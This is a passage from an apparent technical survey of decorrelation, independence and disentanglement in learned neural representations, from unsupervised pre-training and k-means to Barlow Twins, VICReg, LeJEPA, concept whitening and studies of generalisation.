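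They also conjecture that each pre-trained layer disentangles the factors of variation a little further, but they did not measure this. However, they also remark that an RBM does not need to represent an input that is independent of all the others, because a fixed bias already accounts for it. If such an input determines the label, the unsupervised stage may fail to pass it on.

### Whitening and k-means

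The unsupervised objective may matter less than choices that researchers treated as details. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) compared four ways to learn one layer of features: sparse autoencoders, sparse RBMs, Gaussian mixtures and k-means clustering. K-means, the simplest, places K centres among the data, then repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points.

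Coates and colleagues used the same steps to test all four methods. They cut random patches from unlabelled images, normalised the patches' brightness and contrast, optionally whitened them and learned K features. They then computed the features at closely spaced positions in each labelled image, added them up within each quarter of the image and trained a linear classifier on the resulting 4K numbers. They did no fine-tuning, so the labels could not change the features.

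In the best-performing version of k-means, each centre gave one feature, equal to the patch's average distance to all the centres minus its distance to that centre, with negative values set to zero. If a patch is at distances 2, 4 and 6 from three centres, the average is 4 and the features are 2, 0 and 0. About half the features are zero for a typical patch, so the code is moderately sparse.

K-means gave the best results, correctly classifying 79.6% of test images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 97.2% on NORB, a set of pictures of toys. Both figures were higher than any published before, including those from deeper networks. Whitening was crucial for the clustering methods, but its effect on autoencoders and RBMs was unclear. Using many features at closely spaced positions helped every method, often more than changing the learning method did. Coates and Ng later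 reached 82.0% on CIFAR-10 in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks* by stacking layers also trained with simple unsupervised methods.

ICA was not among the four methods, and these results are not necessarily evidence against it. *K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse* (Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) shows that k-means on whitened data can find the same directions as ICA. When the sources are sparse, usually only one or a few have large values at once, so the strongest data points lie near the source directions and attract the cluster centres. Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that this explains the success of k-means. Their result makes features like those of ICA look useful for classification, but it also means that researchers can obtain them by whitening and clustering, without explicitly testing for independence.

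### Why researchers dropped the stage

The network of Le and colleagues already did better than earlier methods on 22,000 categories without pre-training. In 2012, AlexNet won the main ImageNet competition after training from random weights on labeled images alone. Once supervised training alone was good enough, a separate pre-training stage added computation and settings to tune for an uncertain gain.

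Newer techniques probably supplied both benefits that Erhan and colleagues had identified. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Unlike sigmoid units, they don't flatten out for large inputs, so deep networks became easier to optimise. AlexNet also trained on altered copies of its images and switched off random units during training, both of which act as regularisers. Erhan and colleagues had found that more data did not remove the advantage of pre-training, but they had tested only sigmoid networks on small, simple images and warned that other data might give other results.

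*From neural PCA to deep unsupervised learning* (2014) argues that unsupervised pretraining and supervised training have incompatible aims, because most unsupervised methods are designed to keep as much information about the input as possible, while supervised learning is meant to discard whatever is irrelevant to the task. An autoencoder for digits, for instance, has to represent the slant and thickness of every stroke, which a classifier should ignore. The paper proposes an unsupervised network that lets supervised learning select the relevant features. Independence does not solve this problem by itself, since slant could be independent of everything else and still be useless for telling a 3 from an 8.

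Researchers continued to train networks on unlabelled data, but most later work replaced the layer-by-layer stage with self-supervised objectives that train the whole network at once.

### Principal components in eleven layers

In May 2026, *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, by Passi, Robinson and Bonner, revived greedy pre-training as a theory of how brains learn from few images. Its network has eleven layers, each with a fixed part and a learned part. The fixed part applies nine filters to every channel, eight that respond to edges at different orientations and one that blurs. The learned part then forms weighted sums of the filtered channels at each position. A colour image has three channels, so the first layer's filters produce 27 channels. The second layer's filters turn those 27 into 243, and its learned weights reduce them to 64.

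The unsupervised stage learns the weights one layer at a time by principal component analysis (PCA). For each layer, Passi and colleagues average every filtered channel over the whole image, compute the covariance of these averages across images, and use the leading principal components as the weights. This requires no labels, and no layer receives any signal from the layers above it. In preliminary tests, networks trained on 10,000 images predicted brain responses about as well as those trained on 50,000 or 100,000.

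Passi and colleagues first tested whether people could recognise the features. For each of the 50 highest-variance channels in the last layer, they found the 48 images out of a million that activated it most and the 48 that activated it least, then split each group in half. Participants saw one half and chose whether it looked more like the other half of the same group or a half of the opposite group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

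Participants were right 87% of the time for the network trained by PCA on 10,000 images, compared with 68% for an untrained network with the same architecture and 96% for one trained with labels on a million images. When only the last layer used PCA and the others kept random weights, accuracy was 60%, so the benefit depended on applying PCA throughout the network. Participants also responded faster to channels with higher variance (the rank correlation between a channel's position in the variance ranking and response time was 0.37).

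This is good evidence that the unsupervised stage produced recognisable features, though the 68% shows that some of the score came from the architecture. The test did not include a network trained with labels on the same 10,000 images, so it cannot show whether labels or PCA produce more recognisable features from the same data. People could also match images correctly for a channel that isn't monosemantic. If a channel responded to both dogs and cars, each half of its top images would probably contain both.

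The second test used brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. Passi and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict the response at each point in the visual cortex from a network layer's activations, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new photographs. They compared purely supervised networks with hybrids that went through the PCA stage before training on labels. The hybrids used the same images in both stages, so they had no additional data.

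With 1,000 training images, one from each ImageNet category, the hybrid predicted responses substantially better than the supervised network, especially in later layers. With 10,000 images, the two were about equal. With either number of images, PCA alone was much better than no training, and adding labels improved the predictions only from about the sixth layer on.

### Two controls on the unsupervised stage

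The hybrid also needed fewer training images than the supervised network to reach a given accuracy on miniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, even counting the images used in the PCA stage. Passi and colleagues then shuffled the entries of the learned weights before the supervised stage, which left the distribution of weights unchanged. The shuffled network learned about as slowly as one with random weights. As in the similar test on MNIST, the benefit came from the pattern of the weights and not from their sizes.

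For the other control, they froze up to five of the eleven layers after the PCA stage and trained only the rest on labels. Accuracy fell only slightly, but it dropped a lot when the same layers were frozen at random weights, so the later layers could not make up for useless early ones. The PCA features were therefore good enough for this task without further training on labels, at least in the lower half of the network.

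The benefit was clearest on small datasets. Passi and colleagues trained smaller versions of the network on 10 to 100 categories with 10 to 100 images each, using the same images for both stages. The hybrid was more accurate in every combination, but its advantage shrank as the number of categories grew. Together with the brain results, this suggests that an unsupervised stage mainly makes up for a shortage of labelled data, which also helps explain why researchers with millions of labelled images stopped using it.

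### Uncorrelated features are not independent ones

None of these results is evidence for independence, because PCA removes only correlation. Here, even the lack of correlation holds only for channel averages over whole images, and only before the network rescales the vector of channels at each position to length one, which makes the channels dependent.

The shuffling control also cannot show whether the lack of correlation matters, because PCA selects a high-variance subspace and chooses uncorrelated axes within it, and shuffling the weights destroys both. Randomly rotating the axes within the subspace would keep the same information but make the axes correlated. If a network with rotated axes learned just as quickly, the choice of subspace would explain the benefit.

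Passi and colleagues give several reasons for preferring PCA to ICA. They cite a theory that the higher levels of the visual system should devote most resources to the features that vary most, which PCA finds. The fixed filters already detect edges, which ICA learns to detect from natural images. PCA has a unique best solution, whereas the result of ICA depends on the algorithm and its starting point. They also cite work in which groups of principal components, computed from image patches that fade out towards their borders, span filters like those of ICA.

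The last reason shows that PCA may preserve the information in the ICA features, but it doesn't show that PCA finds the features themselves, because different axes can span the same space. Passi and colleagues leave the question of whether ICA would give more interpretable features or a better match to the brain for future work.

### Whether independence survives the labels

Even if an unsupervised stage produced independent features, fine-tuning would change the weights to reduce classification errors, and the usual objective has no term that keeps the features independent.

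It can even reward dependence between hidden units. Suppose that two classes are equally common, and that three hidden units each indicate the correct class 90% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of the three is correct 97.2% of the time, so the classifier gains from using all three. But the units are dependent, since any two of them agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% if they were independent.

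In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) found a similar change in monkeys. They recorded from dozens of neurons in area V4, a middle stage of the visual system. Over several weeks, two macaques learned to tell horizontal from vertical patterns and, in a separate task, one diagonal from the other. Barlow's early theory suggests that learning should make the neurons less redundant. A rival theory, in which each neuron represents a belief that combines the image with expectations from the rest of the brain, predicts that learning should make them more redundant.

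Liu and colleagues measured redundancy with linear Fisher information, which measures how well a weighted sum of the neurons' responses can distinguish the stimuli. They calculated it for the real responses and again after shuffling the trials separately for each neuron, which removes the correlations between neurons. The redundancy is the shuffled value minus the real one. For example, suppose the mean responses of two neurons each rise by one per unit change in the stimulus, with noise of variance one. Without correlations, their total information is 2. If their noise has a correlation ρ, the total is 2/(1 + ρ), so a correlation of one third reduces it to 1.5 and the redundancy is 0.5.

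Redundancy was close to zero at the start of training and increased in both animals and both tasks. By the end, about half of each neuron's information was redundant with that of the other recorded neurons. Information per neuron also rose in all four cases, and the total information in the recorded group rose in three of them. Late in training, redundancy also grew during single trials, over tenths of a second, as the animal gathered evidence.

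These results show that a visual system can improve at a task while its neurons become more redundant, but they do not show that fine-tuning would have the same effect on a pre-trained network. The measure covers only information about the task, not dependence in general. The increase was not consistent when the same animals viewed the patterns passively, and late in training, redundancy was significantly higher during the task than during passive viewing in three of the four cases. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the increase to signals that circulate during the task, from higher areas or between neighbouring neurons, rather than to a lasting change in the feedforward connections. An ordinary image classifier has only feedforward connections, which are set by pre-training.

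There is some evidence that early features persist in artificial networks. Erhan and colleagues compared the filters of a pre-trained network before and after 7.5 million supervised updates. The filters looked much the same, changing least in the first layer and most in the third. But a visual comparison cannot show how dependent the units are. Measuring the units' total correlation before and after fine-tuning would test this more directly.

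Freezing layers avoids the problem for those layers, since their outputs stay as the unsupervised stage left them. Passi and colleagues froze up to five layers in their experiments and lost little accuracy. Any layer that keeps learning from labels needs some other constraint, such as a penalty on correlation or dependence that stays in the objective throughout supervised training.

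## Removing correlation between units during training

A layer that transforms the activations or a penalty in the training objective can impose a constraint throughout training, which removes the need for a separate ICA stage. Most such constraints act on correlation because covariances are easy to compute from a small batch of examples, while total correlation is hard to estimate.

### Batch normalisation and the independent-component layer

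Researchers had long whitened data before giving it to a network. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) moved part of this step inside the network, using a layer that gives each unit a mean of zero and a variance of one over each batch of training examples. With this layer, an image classifier needed 14 times fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. But the layer does not remove the correlations between units. Full whitening would, but it requires repeatedly decomposing a covariance matrix with a row and a column for every unit, which takes a lot of computation in wide layers.

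Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Usage of Batch Normalization and Dropout*, proposed a cheaper substitute, the independent-component layer. It applies batch normalisation and then dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero. If each unit keeps its value with probability p, dropout multiplies the correlation between any two units by p and their mutual information by p². The second result holds because two units can share information only when dropout keeps both, which happens with probability p². (The proof assumes that units are rarely exactly zero beforehand.)

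They added the layer to 12 ResNets (deep convolutional networks) that differed in depth and design. All 12 beat the corresponding ordinary ResNet, by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.8 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The largest gain was from 68.9% to 72.5%.

Independence is probably not the main reason the new layer helps. In these experiments dropout removed only 5% of the activations (p = 0.95), so the mutual information fell by about 10%. The new layer also moved batch normalisation from before the rectified linear units to after them. Chen and colleagues argue separately that this helps because the outputs of rectified units are never negative, so a single example pushes all of the next unit's incoming weights in the same direction, and training zigzags towards a good solution. Chen and colleagues did not test the new position without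 dropout. Dropout also reduces dependence only by adding noise, much as a VAE's encoder does, and practitioners normally switch it off after training.

### Barlow Twins

Barlow's idea of reducing redundancy returned as a training objective in self-supervised learning, where two altered copies of each image take the place of labels. A network trained only to represent both copies alike can collapse, giving every image the same output. Contrastive methods prevent this by pushing the outputs for different images apart. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the network's output units to be uncorrelated with one another.

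Let C be the cross-correlation matrix, in which Cᵢⱼ is the correlation across a batch between output i for the first copies and output j for the second copies. The loss is

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ².

The first sum is zero when each output has the same value for both copies, up to scale. The second is zero when different outputs are uncorrelated. Suppose a network with two outputs gives this matrix:

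| | Output 1, second copy | Output 2, second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1, first copy | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Output 2, first copy | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With λ = 0.005, the value that worked best, the loss is

(0.1² + 0.2²) + 0.005 × (0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.05 + 0.0005 = 0.0505.

The second sum hardly matters here. But the real network has 8,192 outputs, so there are 8,191 off-diagonal entries for each diagonal one, and their combined weight is about 41 times that of the diagonal entry.

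The loss can be zero even when the outputs are completely dependent. If the two outputs are x and x² from the first section, and each is the same for both copies, then C is the identity matrix and L = 0.

Zbontar and colleagues trained a ResNet on ImageNet without labels, froze it and fitted a linear classifier to its features. The classifier was 73.2% accurate, compared with 76.5% for the same architecture trained with labels. When they instead fine-tuned the network on 1% of the labels, it reached 55.0% accuracy, while a network trained only on those labels reached 25.4%.

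In shorter training runs, accuracy was 71.4% with both parts of the loss, 57.3% without the penalty on correlation, and 0.1% (chance level) with that penalty alone. So decorrelation helps in this method, but it is not essential to self-supervised learning, since BYOL, which has no such penalty, reached 74.3% in the main comparison. Stricter decorrelation does not necessarily help. W-MSE, which whitens every batch exactly, reached only 66.3%, although it also differs from Barlow Twins in other ways.

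### VICReg, and when decorrelation implies independence

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun published a related method, VICReg, in 2022. *Self-supervised Learning in Remote Sensing* (2022) describes it as borrowing its decorrelation mechanism from Barlow Twins. VICReg penalises the squared distance between the outputs for the two copies and adds

Σₖ max(0, 1 − √Cov(Z)ₖₖ) + α Σₖ Σⱼ≠ₖ Cov(Z)ₖⱼ²,

where Z contains the outputs for the batch. The first sum penalises any output whose standard deviation is below 1, which prevents collapse, and the second penalises covariance between outputs. For two outputs with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.6 and a covariance of 0.3, the first sum is 0.4 and the second is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, before multiplying by α.

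This penalty also uses only covariances, but both methods apply it to the outputs of a projector, a small non-linear network on top of the main one. After training, researchers discard the projector and use its inputs as the features. Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations*, argue that decorrelating the projector's outputs can make those features pairwise independent.

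For example, take the pair x and y = x². If the projector also computes the square of x, the penalty can detect the dependence, because the covariance between that square and y is 2/3 − (2/3)² = 2/9. In general, two variables are independent if every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence by adding up squared covariances over a large family of functions.

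Mialon and colleagues first consider a projector that applies the same set of non-linear functions to each feature separately. Its covariance penalty between two features equals their HSIC for those functions. The features are therefore pairwise independent when the penalty reaches zero, provided that the functions are rich enough to detect any dependence and the variance term keeps the features from becoming constant.

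Mialon and colleagues extend the result to projectors that alternate wide random linear layers with such functions. This part of the proof looks incomplete. It assumes that if the outputs of a random linear layer are pairwise independent, so are its inputs. But if the layer acts as a rotation and its outputs are independent and non-Gaussian, its inputs are mixtures of those outputs and are generally dependent, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. The extended result also does not cover trained weights, which projectors have in practice. Mialon and colleagues conjecture that these weights stay close enough to their random starting values for the result to hold.

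Even if the theorem holds, pairwise independence is weaker than full independence. For example, the coloured shapes in the first section can be described by three coordinates: colour, shape, and whether the object is a red square or a blue circle. Any two of these are independent, but together they determine the third.

Mialon and colleagues measured small sets of features from ResNets trained on ImageNet. The table compares Barlow Twins and VICReg with supervised training and with SimCLR and DINO, two self-supervised methods that have no covariance penalty.

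| Training method | Average HSIC (lower means less dependent) | Pairs that passed an independence test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.30 | 38% | 67.8% |
| VICReg | 0.39 | 34% | 68.4% |
| SimCLR | 0.40 | 36% | 67.7% |
| DINO | 0.38 | 35% | 70.4% |
| Supervised | 0.20 | 33% | 78.1% |

With every method, only about a third of the pairs passed, so the covariance penalty was far from enforcing pairwise independence. The supervised network had the lowest average dependence, even though it was trained without a penalty on dependence. Across methods, dependence did not predict accuracy. Random projectors produced more independent features than trained ones, but most gave lower accuracy.

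Mialon and colleagues also used the penalty for linear ICA, with a random projector redrawn at every step. On synthetic mixtures, the recovered signals had a correlation of 0.9986 with the true sources, compared with 0.9998 for FastICA and 0.81 for whitening alone. When each mixture then went through its own non-linear function, the correlation fell to 0.85, while a method designed to make all the outputs jointly independent reached 0.98. Even linear ICA failed when the projector was trained instead of random.

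### LeJEPA

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting its representation, or embedding, of one view of an input from its embedding of another, without reconstructing the input. JEPAs can also collapse, which *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) prevents by pushing the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent and have equal variances. In principle, this is a much stronger requirement than zero correlation.

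The argument for equal variances concerns the linear classifiers and regressions that people later fit to the embeddings. If two uncorrelated features have variances v₁ and v₂ with a fixed total, the combined variance of the fitted coefficients is proportional to 1/v₁ + 1/v₂. This sum is 2 when both variances are 1, and about 5.6 when they are 1.8 and 0.2. The argument for a Gaussian shape comes from a separate proof about non-linear predictors, specifically nearest-neighbour and kernel methods. Both arguments assume that the later task is unknown. An embedding that gives more variance to the features a particular task needs could do better on that task.

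The penalty, called SIGReg, relies on the fact that a distribution is fully determined by its projections onto all directions. At each training step, the program draws random directions, projects the embeddings onto them and measures how far each projection is from a standard Gaussian. For the projected values u₁, …, u_N, it computes

N ∫ |(1/N) Σⱼ e^(ituⱼ) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt,

where w is a weighting function. The average inside the bars is the empirical characteristic function, and e^(−t²/2) is its value for a standard Gaussian.

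This test can detect dependence between coordinates even when their covariance is zero. For example, let the first coordinate u be a standard Gaussian variable, and let the second be u or −u with equal probability, so that the points form an X. Both coordinates are Gaussian and their covariance is zero, but the projection at 45 degrees is exactly zero half the time, so it isn't Gaussian. A large vision network trained with LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with its weights frozen and a linear classifier on top.

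### A code with no preferred axes

SIGReg and ICA have opposite aims, since ICA looks for the least Gaussian projections and SIGReg tries to make every projection Gaussian.

Suppose LeJEPA succeeds perfectly, and two coordinates happen to represent an object's size and hue. If we replace them with (size + hue)/√2 and (size − hue)/√2, the new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians, so SIGReg cannot distinguish them from the old ones. Distances between embeddings stay the same, so the loss for matching the two views is also unchanged. A linear classifier with rotated weights makes the same predictions. Yet each new coordinate mixes size with hue. Since every rotation of the code has independent coordinates, we cannot use independence to identify the meaningful axes. Running ICA afterwards would not help, because the coordinates are Gaussian, a case ICA cannot solve.

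Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that in one idealised setting, any embedding that minimises the LeJEPA loss matches the true factors except for this rotation and possibly a reflection. They assume that the factors are independent standard Gaussians, that each factor has a correlation ρ between the two views, and that an unknown non-linear function turns the factors into data. They also assume that the embedding has as many coordinates as there are factors.

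The proof works because non-linear features are harder to match across views. If ρ = 0.9, a linear function of the factors has a correlation of 0.9 between views, but a purely quadratic one has at most 0.9² = 0.81 and a purely cubic one at most 0.73. The best embedding is therefore linear. The proof requires only that the embedding be white, so in this setting decorrelation achieves as much as full independence. Klindt and colleagues also show that, within a broader class of models, only Gaussian factors guarantee linear recovery, but Gaussian factors also leave the axes undetermined.

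The rotation is harmless for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with the rotated factors gives the same actions at the same cost if the cost function treats all directions alike.

*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) found that SIGReg is too weak to make the features isotropic in practice, and that the isotropic target conflicts with the loss for matching views. That loss ties the length of an embedding to its direction, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with a penalty that controls the distributions of length and direction separately and lets them depend on each other. Relaxing the independence requirement in this way raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points, and the network matched LeJEPA in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Because LeJEPA features are not isotropic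 in practice, they may have some distinctive directions, though nothing guarantees that these are meaningful.

Other papers look for information that could fix the axes. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that paired examples determine the rotation between two networks' embeddings, which aligns the networks but does not identify the factors. *SplitJEPA* (2026) uses varied correspondences between observations to separate the factors that stay the same from those that change. *DSReg* (2026) is more ambitious and aims to recover each factor up to order and sign. Even a theorem proving such recovery would not show that people can recognise the recovered factors in a network trained on photographs.

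### Concept whitening

Labels can also determine the rotation. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces a batch normalisation layer with one that whitens the activations and then rotates them so that chosen axes follow concepts such as "airplane" or "bed". The experimenter supplies example images for each concept. Every 20 batches, training adjusts the rotation to increase the average activation of each concept's images along its assigned axis, while keeping the axes perpendicular. Between these adjustments, the network trains on its ordinary classification task.

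Accuracy hardly changed when the new layer was added to four networks already trained to classify 365 kinds of scene. After one more pass through the data, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +0.2 percentage points.

Among other measures of interpretability, Chen, Bei and Rudin ranked test images by their activation on a concept's axis and checked how reliably images of that concept came above the others. The whitened axes generally separated concepts better than either the best single unit of an ordinary network or directions fitted to such a network after training. This is good evidence that the axes follow the labels, but the comparison did not test whether people could interpret them.

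"Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition" measures the ratio of the similarity between images of different concepts to the similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with concept whitening. Adding a loss that used the concept labels, without whitening, only reduced it to 0.85. Rotation does not change the angles between vectors, so most of the improvement with concept whitening probably came from the whitening and not from rotating the axes to match the concepts.

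A named axis can still represent something simpler than the concept it is named after. When the new layer was the network's second, the images that most activated the "airplane" axis generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background. When it was the sixteenth, the top images for each axis matched the intended concept. The method also leaves axes without an assigned concept unexplained.

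Chen, Bei and Rudin acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict, because concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" often occur together. They suggest grouping related concepts, allowing correlation within each group and removing it only between groups.

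## Whether disentangled features improve generalisation

Disentangled features could help a network generalise in three ways. It might need fewer labelled examples to learn a later task. It might recognise new combinations of familiar values, such as a blue circle after training on red circles and blue squares. It might also handle values outside the training range, such as an object larger than any in the training set.

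Researchers have tested all three benefits, mostly on artificial images and mostly by checking whether codes with higher disentanglement scores do better. The evidence for the first is fairly good, although researchers disagree about what causes it. For the other two, disentanglement seems to help only when the encoder has already trained on images like the new ones.

### Fewer examples for visual puzzles

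The most favourable evidence comes from *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste et al., 2019), which adapted Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of human reasoning. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of artificial scenes with the last picture missing, and the network must choose it from six candidates. Between one and three factors, such as wall colour, stay constant along every row. If the walls are green throughout the first row, red throughout the second and blue in the two pictures given in the third, the missing picture must have blue walls too.

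They trained 360 encoders, half on a modified dSprites and half on Shapes3D, using six versions of the VAE, six regularisation strengths and five random seeds. For each encoder, they trained ten relation networks, 3,600 in total, to solve puzzles from the codes. A relation network applies one small network to every pair of pictures, adds up the results and uses a second network to turn the sum into a score for a candidate answer. Every encoder went through an unsupervised stage, so comparing them tests the format of the code, not the value of pre-training.

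During the first 20,000 training steps, the disentanglement scores proposed by Higgins and colleagues and by Kim and Mnih correlated strongly with accuracy on the puzzles. DCI correlated slightly less strongly, and MIG only weakly. By 100,000 steps these correlations had largely disappeared, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor of accuracy. A network with enough examples can apparently learn to work with an entangled code.

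"Few examples" is relative here, because each step used 32 newly generated puzzles, so 20,000 steps used 640,000. The study shows faster learning on a hard task, but not that a few hundred labels would be enough.

In their later work on image pairs, Locatello and colleagues repeated the Shapes3D experiment with codes from Ada-GVAE. They ranked the models by training loss, which can be computed without knowing the factors. Relation networks solved more puzzles when they used codes from models with a lower loss, but again only when the networks had trained on relatively few examples.

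### When the choice of axes can matter

Disentanglement does not obviously reduce the number of examples needed, because an output layer trained on labels can undo an invertible linear mixture of the true factors. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) point out that, if the best fit is unique, an ordinary linear predictor therefore makes the same predictions from the mixture as from the factors, however many examples it is trained on. Disentanglement can help a linear predictor only if something in the training procedure favours particular axes.

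A preference for using few features does this. Suppose that a label equals 3 × size and does not depend on hue, and that size and hue are independent with variance one. From a disentangled code, the predictor needs one weight. If the code instead contains

h₁ = (size + hue)/√2 and h₂ = (size − hue)/√2,

the label is about 2.12h₁ + 2.12h₂, so the predictor needs both coordinates. A predictor limited to one coordinate would explain all the variance in the label with the first code and only half of it with the second.

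Limiting the number of features reduces overfitting with either code, because it leaves fewer ways to fit chance patterns in a small sample. The limit still allows the correct predictor with the disentangled code but usually excludes it with the mixed code, where the resulting error can outweigh the benefit of less overfitting. The disentangled code has this advantage only if the task is sparse, meaning that the label depends on only a few of the factors. If the label depended on all of them, the limit would exclude the correct predictor with both codes.

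Lachapelle and colleagues checked this in a simulation that compared two penalties on the weights. The L₁ penalty adds up their absolute values and tends to set many of them to zero. The L₂ penalty adds up their squares and has no such tendency. A disentangled code with an L₁ penalty gave the lowest error when 5% of the factors mattered to the task and there were very few examples. Removing any one of these conditions (the disentangled code, the L₁ penalty or the sparse task) eliminated most of the advantage. With more examples, all the methods performed about equally well, as also happened with the puzzles.

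They also proved a converse. If a shared encoder serves infinitely many sparse tasks, and the predictor for each must be as sparse as the true one, then under further conditions the best encoder must be disentangled. The factors can be statistically dependent, because the theorem uses the variety of sparse tasks, rather than independence, to identify the axes. A method based on this idea achieved competitive results on miniImageNet while using only a fraction of the features for each task, although that test cannot show whether the features were disentangled.

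### Alignment or information?

Lachapelle and colleagues' theory does not obviously explain the puzzle results, because a relation network has no built-in bias towards using few coordinates. Another explanation is that codes with high disentanglement scores contain more information about the factors.

Low disentanglement scores and poor accuracy may both result from lost information, rather than from how a code arranges the information it keeps. If a code has lost all information about an object's orientation, its mutual information gap (MIG) for orientation is zero, because both terms in the gap are zero. Its MIG averaged over five factors then cannot exceed 0.8, even if it represents the other four perfectly. The code will also fail on any task that depends on orientation.

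Locatello and colleagues raised this possibility in their study of more than 12,000 models. They predicted the factors from the code using either logistic regression or boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. On dSprites and its variants, every disentanglement score except modularity correlated with accuracy. The correlation was weaker on Shapes3D and absent on the other datasets. They could not tell whether disentanglement helped or whether some of the scores also measured how informative the code was.

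Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* that disentangled coordinates are unnecessary for abstract visual reasoning. They found that informativeness predicted performance better than disentanglement did across several datasets, methods of learning the code and reasoning network designs. The two properties were also correlated, which in their view explains the earlier gains.

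Data from van Steenkiste and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. Their decoders mostly reconstructed the images well, and early in training Kim and Mnih's disentanglement score predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. This was also true among the more accurate half of the models, where lower reconstruction error brought little further benefit.

Reconstruction error is a poor measure of information about the factors because it is summed over pixels. A factor that changes few pixels, such as the orientation of a small cube, can be missing from the code without raising the error much. A cleaner test is to rotate a disentangled code before training the reasoning network. The rotation keeps all the information but destroys the factors' alignment with the code's axes, so any loss of accuracy must come from losing that alignment.

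Informativeness probably accounts for much of the advantage on puzzles. The finding that disentanglement is unnecessary does not rule out a smaller effect on learning speed, and the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues shows that disentanglement can have a real effect when the predictor favours using few coordinates.

The case that independence itself improves generalisation is weaker than the case for disentanglement. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) compared the total correlation of the codes with accuracy on later tasks and did not find enough evidence that lowering total correlation improves accuracy.

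### New to the predictor, or new to the encoder

An out-of-distribution image can be new only to the predictor, which learns from labels to read the encoder's codes, or new to the encoder as well. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested these two cases separately in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*.

Their images show a robot finger with three joints next to a cube. The seven factors are the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. The factors are slightly dependent, because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. The dataset contains a million simulated images and 1,809 photographs of the real robot.

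Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Only training on pairs led to high disentanglement, and 29% of the models trained this way had a DCI score above 0.99. They then trained boosted trees and small neural networks to predict the factors from each model's code, and tested these predictors on a kind of image they had not seen. They measured the average error on every factor except colour.

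| Predictor trained on | Tested on | Were the test images new to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cubes | Seven other colours | No | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
| Four neighbouring colours | Four colours outside that range | No | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
| Every second colour | The colours in between | No | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
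| All eight colours | Four further colours | Yes | Weaker, but noticeable for trees |
| All eight colours | Photographs of the real robot | Yes | Minor at best |

A small example shows why disentanglement can help in the first three tests. Suppose one code stores position and colour separately, while a mixed code stores position + colour and position − colour. If the training data contains only red cubes, and red has the value 0, both coordinates of the mixed code equal the position. A decision tree may therefore learn to predict position from the first coordinate. For a test cube at position 0.3 with colour 0.5, that coordinate is 0.8, so the tree puts the cube in the wrong place. A tree trained on the separate code still predicts 0.3, because it cannot split on the colour coordinate, which never varied in training.

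Trees gained more from disentangled features than neural networks did because trees split on one coordinate at a time. A neural network can undo a mixture if it has enough data and capacity. Dittadi and colleagues found that neural networks transferred better only when disentanglement was very high.

When the images were new to the encoder as well as to the predictors, adding noise to the encoder's training images helped more than disentanglement. Half of the encoders had been trained with this noise, which made no difference in the first three tests but significantly reduced the error in the last two. With noise, the predictors located the cube in real photographs with an average error of less than 5% of its range along each axis, although the encoder had been trained only on simulated images.

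All five tests measure whether a predictor still identifies familiar factors correctly when something else changes. None tests whether it can name a colour it has never seen, which is harder. Recognising a combination that was missing from the encoder's own training data is also harder.

### New combinations and values outside the range

Montero and colleagues studied these harder cases in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021). They trained unsupervised disentanglement models on dSprites and Shapes3D, then tested them on images with combinations or ranges of values that were missing from the training data. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, report that this study found only limited generalisation and focused on how well the decoder reconstructed the images. A decoder may fail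 to draw an object that the encoder has represented correctly, so poor reconstructions do not prove that the encoder's representations are bad.

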